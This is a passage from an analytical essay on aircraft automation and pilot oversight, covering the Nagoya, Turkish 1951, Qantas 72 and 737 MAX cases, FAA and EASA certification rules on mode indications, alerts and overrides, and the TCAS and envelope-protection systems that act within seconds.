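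The crew had little to help them notice that the stabilizer was moving. The stabilizer's position indicators and the turning trim wheels were on the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. A sound called the "whooler" accompanied continuous trimming, but only when a pilot used the electric trim switch. Airbus had originally designed it to work in automatic flight too. After British regulators asked for fewer unnecessary warnings in the last moments of an automatic landing, Airbus disabled it whenever an autopilot was in command.

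### Amsterdam, 2009

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (Dutch Safety Board, 2010) traces the aircraft's loss of speed to a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

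The aircraft had two of these altimeters. On the approach, the left one read −8 feet but marked the reading as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch to the right one. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working, so it kept flying the approach while the autothrottle used a height that put the aircraft on the runway.

Air traffic control had brought the flight in above its descent path. To reach it, the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. The autothrottle then changed to a mode that closes the throttles for touchdown, normally below 27 feet, and both pilots' displays showed RETARD. This was an indirect mode change, because the crew had selected a rate of descent but had not told the autothrottle to stop maintaining speed. The aircraft needed to lose both speed and height at that point, so idle engines did not look wrong.

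The aircraft reached the descent path at about 1,300 feet with the engines still at idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the path as the aircraft slowed. At 750 feet the speed fell below the selected 144 knots while the crew were busy with the landing checklist. The crew made a mode error of omission by leaving the speed to the autothrottle, which was no longer controlling it.

Twenty-four seconds later, at about 460 feet, the stick shaker warned of a stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but as the captain took over, the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began. Nobody selected full thrust for another six seconds, and by then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover.

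### Why a stated reason was not enough

Both aircraft displayed their modes. The captain at Nagoya repeatedly told the first officer that they were in go-around mode, and RETARD was on both displays at Amsterdam for more than 80 seconds before the stall warning. These labels were accurate and gave a brief reason for what the automation was doing, so both aircraft might have satisfied a rule that required only a true statement of the reason.

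The labels left out consequences that the crews needed to know about. At Nagoya, the autopilot was moving the stabilizer towards its limit while the first officer pushed the other way. At Amsterdam, the engines would stay at idle even if the speed dropped below 144 knots.

A better explanation might have helped at Amsterdam if it had included the altimeter reading. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and the third pilot, who was there to observe, mentioned the altimeter failure about a minute before the stall warning. But the pilots' manuals did not explain how that failure would affect the autothrottle. A message such as "throttles closed for landing: height −8 feet" would have linked the closed throttles to the faulty reading, and anyone who read it at 1,300 feet would have seen the mistake.

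Even a good explanation would have left the Nagoya crew with a control problem. The captain knew almost immediately which mode the aircraft was in, but the crew could not get out of it. Disconnecting the autopilots took the aircraft out of the mode, but the crew then had to realise that the stabilizer was far out of position and trim it back. At Amsterdam, moving the thrust levers was not enough as long as the autothrottle could move them back.

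The premises support a broader duty than explanation. People who supervise a powerful system need to see the effects of its actions while they can still change them, and they need controls that work in the system's current mode. A reason is useful when it helps them see those effects in time or use those controls.

### Who gets the blame

Powerful, silent automation can also be unfair to its operators. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving automation and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the machine's reputation, despite having had little control over what the machine did.

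Accounts of Turkish 1951 differ in emphasis. Lacagnina (2010), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, opened with the pilots' failure to heed the falling airspeed and their "uncoordinated and incorrect" response to the stall warning. The Dutch Safety Board put the altimeter and autothrottle first in its conclusion, followed by the crew's failure to monitor the speed and recover properly. Dekker is a party to this dispute, since he wrote the board's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009).

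FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese investigators blamed both Airbus and China Airlines for the Nagoya crash. The investigators listed twelve contributing factors, including the captain's delay in taking over and the lack of a direct warning that the stabilizer was out of position.

Elish's idea rests on the familiar moral principle that it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. That principle only partly excuses the Turkish crew. The Dutch investigators accepted that the pilots could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false height. But the pilots could see their airspeed, and they had not finished preparing for the landing at 500 feet, although their airline's rules required them to abandon it in such poor visibility if they were not ready by 1,000 feet.

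A duty to explain could make this unfairness worse if a manufacturer could satisfy it with a message. Lawyers could then cite the word RETARD as proof that the crew had been told. The manufacturer would have shifted responsibility to the pilots without giving them more control.

### Three objections

Systems that hardly ever fail arguably do not need to explain themselves. Electronic stability control works well without explaining its actions. Boeing took a similar view of the altimeter problem. In 2004 its safety board discussed two flights on which the autothrottle had closed the throttles at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. Very few of the roughly 13,000 reports a year on that generation of 737 concerned altimeter faults that affected the automatic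 flight system.

But that reasoning relies on pilots noticing the problem, and silence makes that harder. Silence can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Flight data from several airlines showed that false altimeter readings occurred several times as often as pilots reported them. Turkish Airlines had two similar incidents shortly before the crash, but the crews did not report them because the fault could not be reproduced on the ground and did not recur on the way home. Those crews landed safely, so Boeing was right that pilots could cope, but with so many cases unreported, it had weaker grounds for judging how often they would have to.

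Reliability in the usual sense also doesn't prevent crashes like the one at Nagoya, where the commission found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The autopilot carried out a go-around as designed while the crew was trying to land. The argument for silence is stronger when a system acts briefly, has little authority and leaves the person's controls working normally.

Another objection is that people cannot use explanations in an emergency. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission itself said that stress restricts people's ability to think, and that training can only partly counter this. The Turkish crew belatedly selected full thrust nine seconds after the stall warning, and that was too little time to study a message about altimeters.

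This is a good reason to keep messages short and a better reason to give them earlier. At Nagoya, the stabilizer began moving 39 seconds before the automatic thrust increase. The commission believed that a continuous sound during that movement would have led the crew to suspect a problem and check the automation. It did not test this with pilots, and alerts do not always help. The Turkish crew heard four false landing-gear warnings on the way down, while the captain's display showed −8 feet, and still did not work out what the altimeter fault would do to the throttles. At Nagoya, a sound during the stabilizer's movement would at least have drawn attention to the right part of the aircraft.

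The most serious objection is that better engineering would remove the need for automation to tell anyone what it is doing. Airbus had already designed a modification that, above 400 feet, would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed on the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. The commission thought it would have kept flight 140 out of trouble. At Amsterdam, software that compared the two altimeters could have detected that they disagreed. Dekker and Woods accept that individual accidents often have direct engineering solutions, but object to treating each accident as an isolated design fault.

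The history of the Airbus modification supports them. After a pilot and an autopilot worked against each other on an A300-600 in 1985, Airbus developed a function that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot. French regulators approved it in 1988, but it did not apply in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. Two more serious incidents followed, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both involving go-around mode. Airbus extended the function to that mode in June 1993 but only recommended that airlines install it. China Airlines decided to wait until its flight computers needed repair, and none did before the crash, so the aircraft that crashed had the 1988 function but not the 1993 extension.

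So engineers had fixed the problem in the modes where they expected it, but pilots ran into it in another. The fix also made the autopilot easier to direct, so it does not count against the broader argument. Dekker and Woods do not show that designers should always spend money on better feedback before more reliable sensors, and sometimes the sensor will be the better investment. But even the 1993 modification did not cover a go-around below 400 feet, where a pilot who pushed against the autopilot could still drive the stabilizer out of position and would know only by noticing the trim wheel turning.

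## What aircraft certification requires systems to tell pilots

Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. In the United States, the FAA issues one once the manufacturer shows that the design meets part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a parallel code, CS-25, and a manufacturer must satisfy both to sell in both markets.

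Five sections of part 25 largely determine what automation has to tell pilots. They cover what a system is doing, whether it has failed and how the crew can take over. None of them requires a system to give its reason for an action, although the FAA recommends this in one case in its guidance on automatic thrust.

| Section | What it covers | What pilots must get |
|---|---|---|
| 25.672 | Automatic systems the aircraft needs for acceptable handling | A warning of dangerous failures and a way to counter them |
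| 25.1302 | Equipment the crew uses | Information for their tasks, predictable behaviour and a means to intervene |
| 25.1309 | Aircraft systems in general | Information about unsafe conditions that lets them respond |
| 25.1322 | Alerts | Enough information to identify the problem and choose a response |
| 25.1329 | Autopilot, autothrottle and displayed steering commands | The current mode, mode changes, and no hazard from overriding the system |

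### Behaviour that pilots can predict

Section 25.1302 comes closest to Wiener's four cockpit questions. It requires the "operationally-relevant behavior" of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. EASA adopted the rule in 2006, and the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) brought it into US law. Both versions came from a working group on how cockpit design contributes to pilot error. The FAA reworded one paragraph for clarity without intending to change its effect. The section was still in force in August 2026, according to *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

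Pilots may not need a system's reasons if they can predict what it will do, but to predict that, they have to know what the system is responding to. The Amsterdam crew could have foreseen the closed throttles only if they had known which altimeter the autothrottle used and what a false reading would make it do. A strict certification engineer could therefore argue that a system is not predictable unless it displays some of its reasons, and the wording neither confirms nor rules out that argument.

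The section's paragraph on awareness covers only the effects of the crew's own actions, and only if the crew needs to know them to fly safely. A system that acts without a command has to meet the more general requirement of predictability.

A bigger gap may be that the section covers only equipment "intended for flightcrew members' use". MCAS had no switch or display of its own, so a manufacturer could argue that such a system was not for the crew's use. On that reading, a designer could avoid the rule by hiding the system completely.

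The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to go further and promote designs that keep pilots involved in controlling the aircraft. It argued that pilots who take part understand the situation better and intervene sooner than pilots who only monitor. The FAA declined to require this for every system because it could overload the crew. But it agreed that a design should let pilots understand the situation, detect failures and recognise in time that they need to intervene.

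### Warnings when something fails

Section 25.672, which dates from 1970, covers stability augmentation systems, which automatically help keep an aircraft steady, and other automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the handling requirements. *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (FAA, 2022) requires a warning for any failure that could be unsafe if pilots did not know about it. Pilots must be able to notice the warning without looking for it. They must also be able to make an initial correction without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal direction.

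MCAS appears to be a system of this kind, since Boeing added it to correct the 737 MAX's handling near a stall. Pulling back on the column, the normal way to raise the nose, did not stop it. But the rule lets designers provide an off switch instead, and the MAX had cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew used them and then could not move the stabilizer by hand. An off switch can satisfy the requirement for an initial correction without undoing what the system has already done. What happened after one vane failed is harder to reconcile with a separate paragraph, which requires the aircraft to stay safely controllable after any single failure, at any approved speed or altitude.

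The required warning applies only to failures, so it would not have activated at Nagoya, where no malfunction contributed to the crash.

Section 25.1309 covers aircraft systems more generally. Manufacturers must show that failures with more serious consequences are less likely to occur. For a catastrophic failure, the target probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. The section, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal regulations, also requires warnings that alert the crew to unsafe conditions and enable them to respond.

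Warnings to pilots affect the safety calculation. If a manufacturer can assume that pilots will recognise and correct a failure, it can put the failure in a less serious category and accept a higher probability of it happening. Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major" partly on that assumption.

Section 25.1322 requires alerts to give pilots enough information to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do, and to remain intelligible when several appear together. Warnings call for an immediate response and cautions for a later one, and both must reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Designers must also limit false and nuisance alerts.

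This section comes closest of the five to requiring an explanation, because pilots often cannot identify a condition without learning something about its cause. But identifying the condition may not explain the automation's behaviour. A working AOA DISAGREE alert would have warned the Lion Air crew that the two vanes' readings differed. They would still have had to work out that this was why the nose kept dropping.

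An alert also depends on something detecting the failure. Engineers call a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. Until 2024, US rules allowed the FAA to certify a design in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such a combination if either failure could stay latent for more than one flight.

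Manufacturers must now list any maintenance tasks their assessments find necessary among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. A mechanic may therefore find a hidden fault that no pilot would have seen. EASA adopted consistent criteria for such assessments in January 2020. Almost every organisation that commented on the US proposal asked the FAA to match the European rules more closely. The FAA did so, although some differences remain.

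### Why the feel of the aircraft is not enough

The FAA traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced pilots' workload but left them responsible for the flight path. It expected at least one pilot to watch the autopilot at all times and correct it promptly if it misbehaved. In 1999 the agency proposed a policy statement, ANM-99-01, that examined how pilots were supposed to notice. The final version, the FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, followed in February 2001. It listed three sources of awareness that the agency had accepted in certifying every autopilot up to then:

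- training or procedures that the crew follows
- a dedicated system that detects failures and announces them
- cues from the aircraft itself, such as a change in its attitude or engine noise

Accidents and incidents had shown that cues from the aircraft alone were not reliable. In a case that the NTSB began investigating in 1991, an airliner was cruising at about 31,000 feet when the crew noticed failure lights for the inertial navigation system. Their instruments showed the aircraft in a steep right bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered, but nobody was hurt. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that pilots would barely feel it.

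An autopilot can also hide cues when it is working properly. As ice builds up on the wings, a pilot flying by hand can feel the controls respond differently. An autopilot compensates until it reaches the limit of its authority, then disconnects. The pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and handling badly.

The FAA kept the other two sources but wanted autopilots to give earlier alerts. Pilots should hear a sound and see a caution before a gradual problem becomes hard to recover from, if possible early enough to put their hands on the controls. Engineers call this "bark before bite". The agency also pointed out that automatic disconnection is not always the safest response, particularly when the aircraft is badly out of trim.

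Some commenters worried that an autopilot would have to stay connected after a failure to give the alert time to sound. The FAA clarified that an advance alert is necessary only for conditions that build up or persist, not for a fault that requires immediate disconnection. Another commenter thought that more alerts would make pilots depend on them and monitor less. The agency replied that alerts supplement vigilance, as existing terrain and engine warnings do. It did not cite an experiment showing that pilots would stay equally vigilant.

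ANM-99-01 was guidance, and certification offices could depart from it. The FAA intended it to apply until the agency had revised its autopilot rules.

### Autopilots and pilots who push back

The revised section 25.1329, which took effect in 2006, covers the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director, which displays steering commands for a pilot to follow. The cockpit must show the current mode, any mode that is armed to take over, and any change of mode. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because the system may have changed mode after the pilot set the switch. If the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning.

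Under the section, the autopilot also "may not create a potential hazard" when pilots override it by pushing on the controls. In the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the FAA listed Nagoya among the accidents that led to the revision. It treated a pilot's override as a normal event, so a resulting disconnection must cause no more than a minor disturbance.

Dassault, which makes business jets, disagreed. It supported reasonable protection against overrides but held that pilots were responsible for knowing their systems and using the proper procedures. The agency replied that several accidents and incidents in the previous 15 years had started with an override, and that pilots do not always follow their training. A pilot might override the autopilot because they need to avoid another aircraft at once, or might push on the controls to help an autopilot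 that seems to be performing badly.

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) recommends meeting this requirement by having the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushes the controls with significant force. On some aircraft, a threshold of 25 pounds has proved suitable outside the approach. If a pilot keeps pushing with too little force to disconnect the autopilot, the automatic trim should not run in the opposite direction and leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim, as happened at Nagoya.

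The FAA also recommends that mode displays show, as simply as possible, what the system is doing, what it will do next, and its target speed, heading or altitude. That covers two of Wiener's questions. His question about why the system is acting applies when the autothrottle engages itself, for example to stop the aircraft from flying too slowly. "The reason for automatic engagement should be clear and obvious to the flightcrew," according to the guidance. Otherwise, a crew that hears the engines speed up without a command might pull the levers back even though the aircraft needs the extra thrust.

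An accurate mode label may not be enough, as at Amsterdam. The FAA acknowledges that labels have sometimes been unclear or easy for busy crews to miss. It recommends flashing a newly active mode's label or drawing a box around it for a short time, such as ten seconds, and adding an alert if missing the change would be dangerous enough.

The adequacy of cockpit indications came up again in October 2026, over flight-computer software on the 737 MAX that can drop vertical navigation after a go-around. Vertical navigation makes the aircraft follow a programmed climb or descent. ANM-99-01 describes an autopilot's change from levelling off to holding altitude as significant but expected. If the autopilot stops following a vertical path and merely holds a rate of climb or descent, the change is significant and unexpected, so the crew needs an appropriate indication. Losing vertical navigation resembles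 the unexpected change, and it would happen when both pilots are already busy.

The guidance does not call for alerts when a system puts the aircraft out of trim on purpose, and it gives certain speed trim systems as examples. For these systems it recommends other indications "where appropriate". This exception would not have determined how to certify MCAS, an extension of speed trim that worked only with the autopilot off. But it reflects an assumption that deliberate trimming is harmless, which the two 737 MAX crashes disproved.

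Section 25.1329 also requires a means of preventing the system from guiding the aircraft to an unsafe speed. Dassault pointed out that the proposed wording seemed to require automatic prevention, and the FAA changed it to also allow an alert followed by pilot intervention. An alert protects people only if it comes early enough for the pilot to intervene.

The agency estimated that the displays would be the cheapest part of the new rule. Designing better mode indications and alerts would cost $120,000 per new aircraft type and almost nothing per aircraft built. Protection against overrides would cost $200,000 per type and $12,000 per aircraft, mainly for a force sensor on the control column. Speed protection would cost $210,000 per type and $40,000 per aircraft. The estimates were for business jets, since larger airliners already met the main requirements or could do so at little cost.

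The safety benefit was harder to establish. The FAA calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented seven catastrophic accidents in 34 years, or four at a lower discount rate. In a recent 20-year period, it had found four relevant incidents and no accidents involving these jets. It reached seven by making the generous assumption that every incident was a potential crash, though it also expected the risk to grow as business jets got more complex autopilots.

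### How manufacturers show compliance

A manufacturer can't prove by calculation alone that pilots will understand a display. For autopilots, the FAA accepts a combination of analysis, laboratory tests, simulator trials and flight tests, and advises the manufacturer to agree on the methods early. It also suggests cognitive task analysis, a study of what pilots must notice, remember and decide at each step of a task.

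Section 25.1302 also requires manufacturers to consider which mistakes crews might reasonably make with the equipment in service and, as far as practicable, to give crews a way to detect and manage those mistakes. The FAA gives the example of a crew that ignores a valid alert because it believes the alert is false. The crew may have learned to do so from frequent nuisance alerts, in which case the design contributed to the error. Manufacturers do not have to address errors caused by poor manual flying skills, recklessness or malice.

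The guidance for this section emphasizes that when displays conflict, the manufacturer should state what the crew should conclude and what they should do. For a failed vane on the 737 MAX, Boeing would have had to explain what pilots should make of a stall warning, disagreeing airspeeds and a trim wheel that kept turning. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced only the turning trim wheel.

The required effort depends partly on how unusual the equipment is. Manufacturers need to document features that are novel, complex or highly integrated, along with any new assumptions that could affect training time or crew procedures. This keeps routine work manageable, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to describe a new function as an extension of an old one.

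Tests also depend on assumptions about how fast pilots react. Section 25.1329 assumes that a pilot begins to correct a dangerous deviation within a reasonable time. In traditional flight tests of autopilot faults, the test pilot waits three seconds after recognising a fault in cruise before starting to recover, and one second on approach. The wait starts when an ordinary crew would have recognised the fault, so the result depends heavily on when the test team judges that to be. In the 1991 case, the aircraft was banked steeply before anyone noticed.

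The NTSB earlier recommended that the FAA give its engineers guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions and data in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA included guidance on this with its 2024 system safety rule.

### What Cessna and Garmin objected to

None of the six organisations that commented on section 25.1302 opposed it, and Boeing welcomed it. Cessna called its content "good and valuable" but expected high costs for human-factors specialists, analysis and documentation. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, said that very few applicants had truly complied with the European version and that many had found it expensive.

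The FAA replied that manufacturers would have to meet the European rule anyway to sell their aircraft in Europe, so an equivalent US rule would add no cost. For the same reason, it counted no additional safety benefit. This was a reasonable case for matching the European rule, but it did not establish how much safer the requirements make aircraft or whether the added safety is worth the expense.

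Cessna also objected to "highly subjective criteria", which it thought regulators and even individual offices would interpret differently. The FAA answered that disagreement came from having no criteria at all, and that the guidance would improve with experience. Both companies were concerned about who would judge compliance. The FAA often delegates findings of compliance to approved engineers outside the agency, but it had no process for delegating findings on human factors. Cessna expected delays while applicants waited for the FAA's few specialists. The agency acknowledged the problem and said it would initially review delegates' recommendations itself.

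Cessna also objected to the rule, which it read as requiring the flight manual to cover every possible function of every piece of equipment. It argued that for a flight management system, the computer that stores and follows the planned route, this would produce a huge document of little use to pilots. The FAA agreed that pilots needed only the necessary information, and added that a major purpose of the rule was to make the installed systems, rather than the manual, provide it.

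That answer sets a higher standard than Boeing's critics sometimes do when they focus on MCAS's absence from the manual. Pilots could have learned from the manual that MCAS existed, but the aircraft would still have given them no indication that MCAS was running the trim motor. Manufacturers had also complained that the manual requirements proposed in ANM-99-01, read literally, would make them reproduce long chains of software logic. The FAA partly agreed and focused the final version on limitations, procedures and essential operating information.

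The FAA's least satisfactory reply concerned pilots' previous experience. Cessna observed that pilots perceive the same equipment differently depending on what they have flown before. The FAA said the rule was not meant to deal directly with this bias, and designs did not have to compensate for deficiencies in training or experience. But on the MAX, a pilot's correct training on the 737 NG created the false expectation about the control column.

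### How derivative aircraft keep older rules

Manufacturers often develop new versions of aircraft they have already certified. The changed-product rule, section 21.101, determines which safety standards the new version has to meet. A significant change normally has to meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. According to the FAA, the manufacturer can keep an older standard in any of these cases:

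- The change to the aircraft is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting it would be impractical, meaning that the cost would be out of proportion to the safety benefit.

The FAA can decide separately for each requirement whether compliance would be impractical. It explained in 2006 that a manufacturer updating an autopilot might have to meet some paragraphs of section 25.1329 but not others. A change limited to the autopilot and related systems counts as significant only if it adds a substantially new function.

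Such exceptions exist for good reasons, since redesigning an entire cockpit for a new engine could be expensive and introduce new errors, especially for crews who fly both versions. But each exception is judged against the cost of changing an old design, so an aircraft can gain new automation but keep a decades-old alerting system.

Boeing certified the 737 MAX by amending a 1967 type certificate. It applied in 2012, before section 25.1302 took effect in July 2013. The modern version of section 25.1322 was already in force, but the FAA accepted that full compliance would be impractical for the 737. The MAX therefore kept many of the separate warning lights and sounds of earlier 737s, whereas newer Boeing airliners have a central display that lists faults by urgency.

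Congress tried to end this arrangement in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. In December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the Act became law. The exemption covered the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which Boeing had not finished certifying.

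Under the exemption's conditions, the MAX 10 must have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must have the same features on their other MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots who move between versions of the MAX are safer if all versions have the same alerts.

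The conditions would have addressed much of what the accident crews faced. With a third source of data, the aircraft's computers could identify the faulty vane, and the pilots could turn off a stick shaker that would otherwise distract them for the whole flight. A central list of faults would help with a wider range of failures, including some that have not yet occurred on a MAX. Congress chose the more specific remedy, which also preserved the common cockpit.

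### Disclosure after the 737 MAX

Section 105 of the 2020 Act addresses the secrecy around MCAS. The FAA must require airliner manufacturers to disclose any system that, without a crew command, operates a function critical to controlling the aircraft or changes its flight path or airspeed. Manufacturers must describe what the system is for, how it works and how it can fail. They must also disclose any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it, and tell the agency about changes during development.

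Under these requirements, Boeing would have had to report both the MCAS software and the handling problem it was meant to solve. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it would have had to report that change too.

Pilots get some of the same information, because section 105 requires the aircraft's manuals to describe any such system and give procedures for dealing with its failure or abnormal behaviour. The FAA implemented the section through interim notices and proposed a permanent regulation in 2024.

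The law therefore requires an explanation of why a system exists and what it can do, but not an explanation each time the system acts. The general explanation can help regulators question a design before anyone flies it and help pilots practise the right response. But the Ethiopian crew had the FAA's emergency directive and still crashed, and section 105 does not require the cockpit to show which system is moving the trim.

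## Aircraft systems that overrule pilots within seconds

Some aircraft systems act when there is no time to consult the pilot. A fighter diving at 500 knots covers nearly 1,300 feet in a second and a half. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots cover almost nine nautical miles in 35 seconds. In that time, each crew has to find the other aircraft, and the two crews have to choose different directions.

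Designers have dealt with this shortage of time in several ways. Flight envelope protection keeps a pilot from flying too slowly, too fast or too steeply. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, issues commands to climb or descend. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls the fighter away from the ground, and Garmin Autoland can land a small aircraft if the pilot is unable to.

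| System | Trigger | Authority | What the pilot is told | How the pilot can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus envelope protection | Aircraft nears a limit on bank, pitch, speed, load or angle of attack | Limits what the sidestick can command, and can lower the nose | Before and during: limit marks on the display. After: a message if protection is lost | No dedicated control; only by switching off computers or data units |
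| Boeing 777 envelope protection | Similar limits | Makes the controls heavier or pushes them back | During: the force itself | Push or pull harder |
| TCAS | Possible collision within about 15 to 35 seconds | Gives an order, which the pilot normally flies | Before: a traffic alert. During: a spoken order and a target climb or descent rate. After: "clear of conflict" | Disregard the order, against the rules in most cases |
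| Auto-GCAS | Last 1.5 seconds in which the aircraft can still miss the ground | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g | Before: two converging arrowheads. After: control returns | Override it, or switch it off beforehand |
| Garmin Autoland | Someone presses a button, or the pilot seems unresponsive | Flies the aircraft to a stop on a runway | Throughout: voice and screen messages, plus radio calls to controllers | Disconnect the autopilot |

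### Limits that hold and limits that yield

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Airbus programmed these computers to enforce firm limits. In "normal law", the computers' mode when everything is working, the pilot of an A320 cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose beyond 30 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the sidestick moves. The bank limit roughly matches the load limit, because a level turn at a bank angle of φ requires a load of 1/cos φ, which reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees.

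Under angle-of-attack protection, the sidestick commands the angle of attack directly once that angle passes a certain value, and even a fully pulled stick cannot take the aircraft past a maximum set below the stall. If the computers receive too high a reading, they lower the nose without a command from the pilot.

Boeing's 777 resists pilots rather than overruling them. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, and near a stall the column gets heavier, but a determined pilot can overcome both. Pilots can also feel from the force where the limit is and which way the system is pushing. An Airbus sidestick feels the same at the limit as anywhere else, so pilots have to rely on green marks on the attitude display and coloured bands on the speed scale.

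The case for firm limits is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. The captain who ditched an A320 in the Hudson River in 2009 did this just before touching the water. The NTSB found that envelope protection had let him do it without risking a stall, although the same software damped his last attempts to raise the nose.

Supporters of Boeing's approach can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell some 30,000 feet off California in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, twice what an Airbus in normal law would have allowed, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. They may not have needed all of that force, though, and firm limits might have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

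Part 25 does not cover such limits, so the FAA sets extra requirements for them, called special conditions. Those for the Airbus A350 require the limits to take effect smoothly and not to interfere with the pilot's ability to change the flight path as needed. A failure, including a sensor failure, must not restrict the aircraft so tightly that it can no longer manoeuvre safely, and the crew must get an alert if a failure changes the limits. The crew must also be able to tell when the system, without a pilot's command, has moved a control surface nearly as far as it can go.

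These conditions do not require the aircraft to give a reason when it enforces a limit. That seems reasonable when the pilot has just pushed the stick towards the limit and can see the mark on the display, but less so when the pilot has not touched the stick.

### Qantas 72

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received many warnings, most of them spurious, according to the accident history *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*. Two minutes later the nose dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the flight control computers had lowered the nose in response to spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

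When Qantas flight QF72 pitched down, the captain pulled back, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds and threw most people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker drop followed within three minutes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reported that 119 people were injured.

These computers compared readings from more than one sensor, whereas MCAS relied on one. When a value jumped, they ignored it and used the last good reading for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as that period ended, they could treat it as valid. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

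No cockpit indication showed the crew that envelope protection had acted on bad data. They received false stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of fault messages that returned as soon as the crew dealt with them. They could not tell whether the aircraft would dive again, so they diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia.

An explanation during those two seconds would have been useless, but one in the two minutes beforehand could have helped. If the crew had known that the faulty unit could make the aircraft dive, they could have told everyone to fasten their seat belts and switched the unit off. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for switching it off. In December 2008, the crew of another Qantas A330 followed this procedure when the same kind of fault occurred, and the aircraft didn't dive. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the procedure prevented a dive,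 because the aircraft that dived in October had also had the fault in 2006 without diving.

Kevin Sullivan, the captain of Qantas 72, later said of the 737 MAX crashes, "The road is different, but the destination is the same," on AIN's podcast *Flight Deck Automation after Indonesia and Ethiopia*. Both cases involved false angle-of-attack data and an uncommanded dive. But MCAS kept moving the stabilizer further from its normal position, whereas Sullivan's aircraft switched after the second drop to a backup mode without the protection that had pushed the nose down, and he could fly it to a landing.

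A Lufthansa A321 came closer to the MAX pattern in November 2014. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at the same reading during the climb from Bilbao, so comparing the three did not expose the fault. Envelope protection put the aircraft into a descent of about 4,000 feet, and the pilots then had to hold the stick back to stay level. This crew had time to get an explanation, but had to get it from outside the aircraft, by exchanging messages with engineers on the ground. They eventually switched off an air data unit, which took the aircraft out of normal law.

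### Orders to climb or descend

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how long each will take to reach its closest point. In the simplest case, this time is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the time falls below a threshold and the aircraft will also be too close vertically, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". The threshold is 35 seconds at cruising altitude and as little as 15 seconds at lower altitudes. A traffic advisory normally comes first and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft.

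The pilot's display shows roughly where the other aircraft is and what vertical speed to fly, but not why TCAS chose a climb over a descent. The choice depends partly on the other aircraft, because the two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

Pilots are supposed to begin responding to a TCAS order within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Each further five seconds of deliberation therefore reduces separation by about 125 feet, and TCAS aims for only 300 to 700 feet. Giving the order without a reason makes sense here, provided that both crews obey it.

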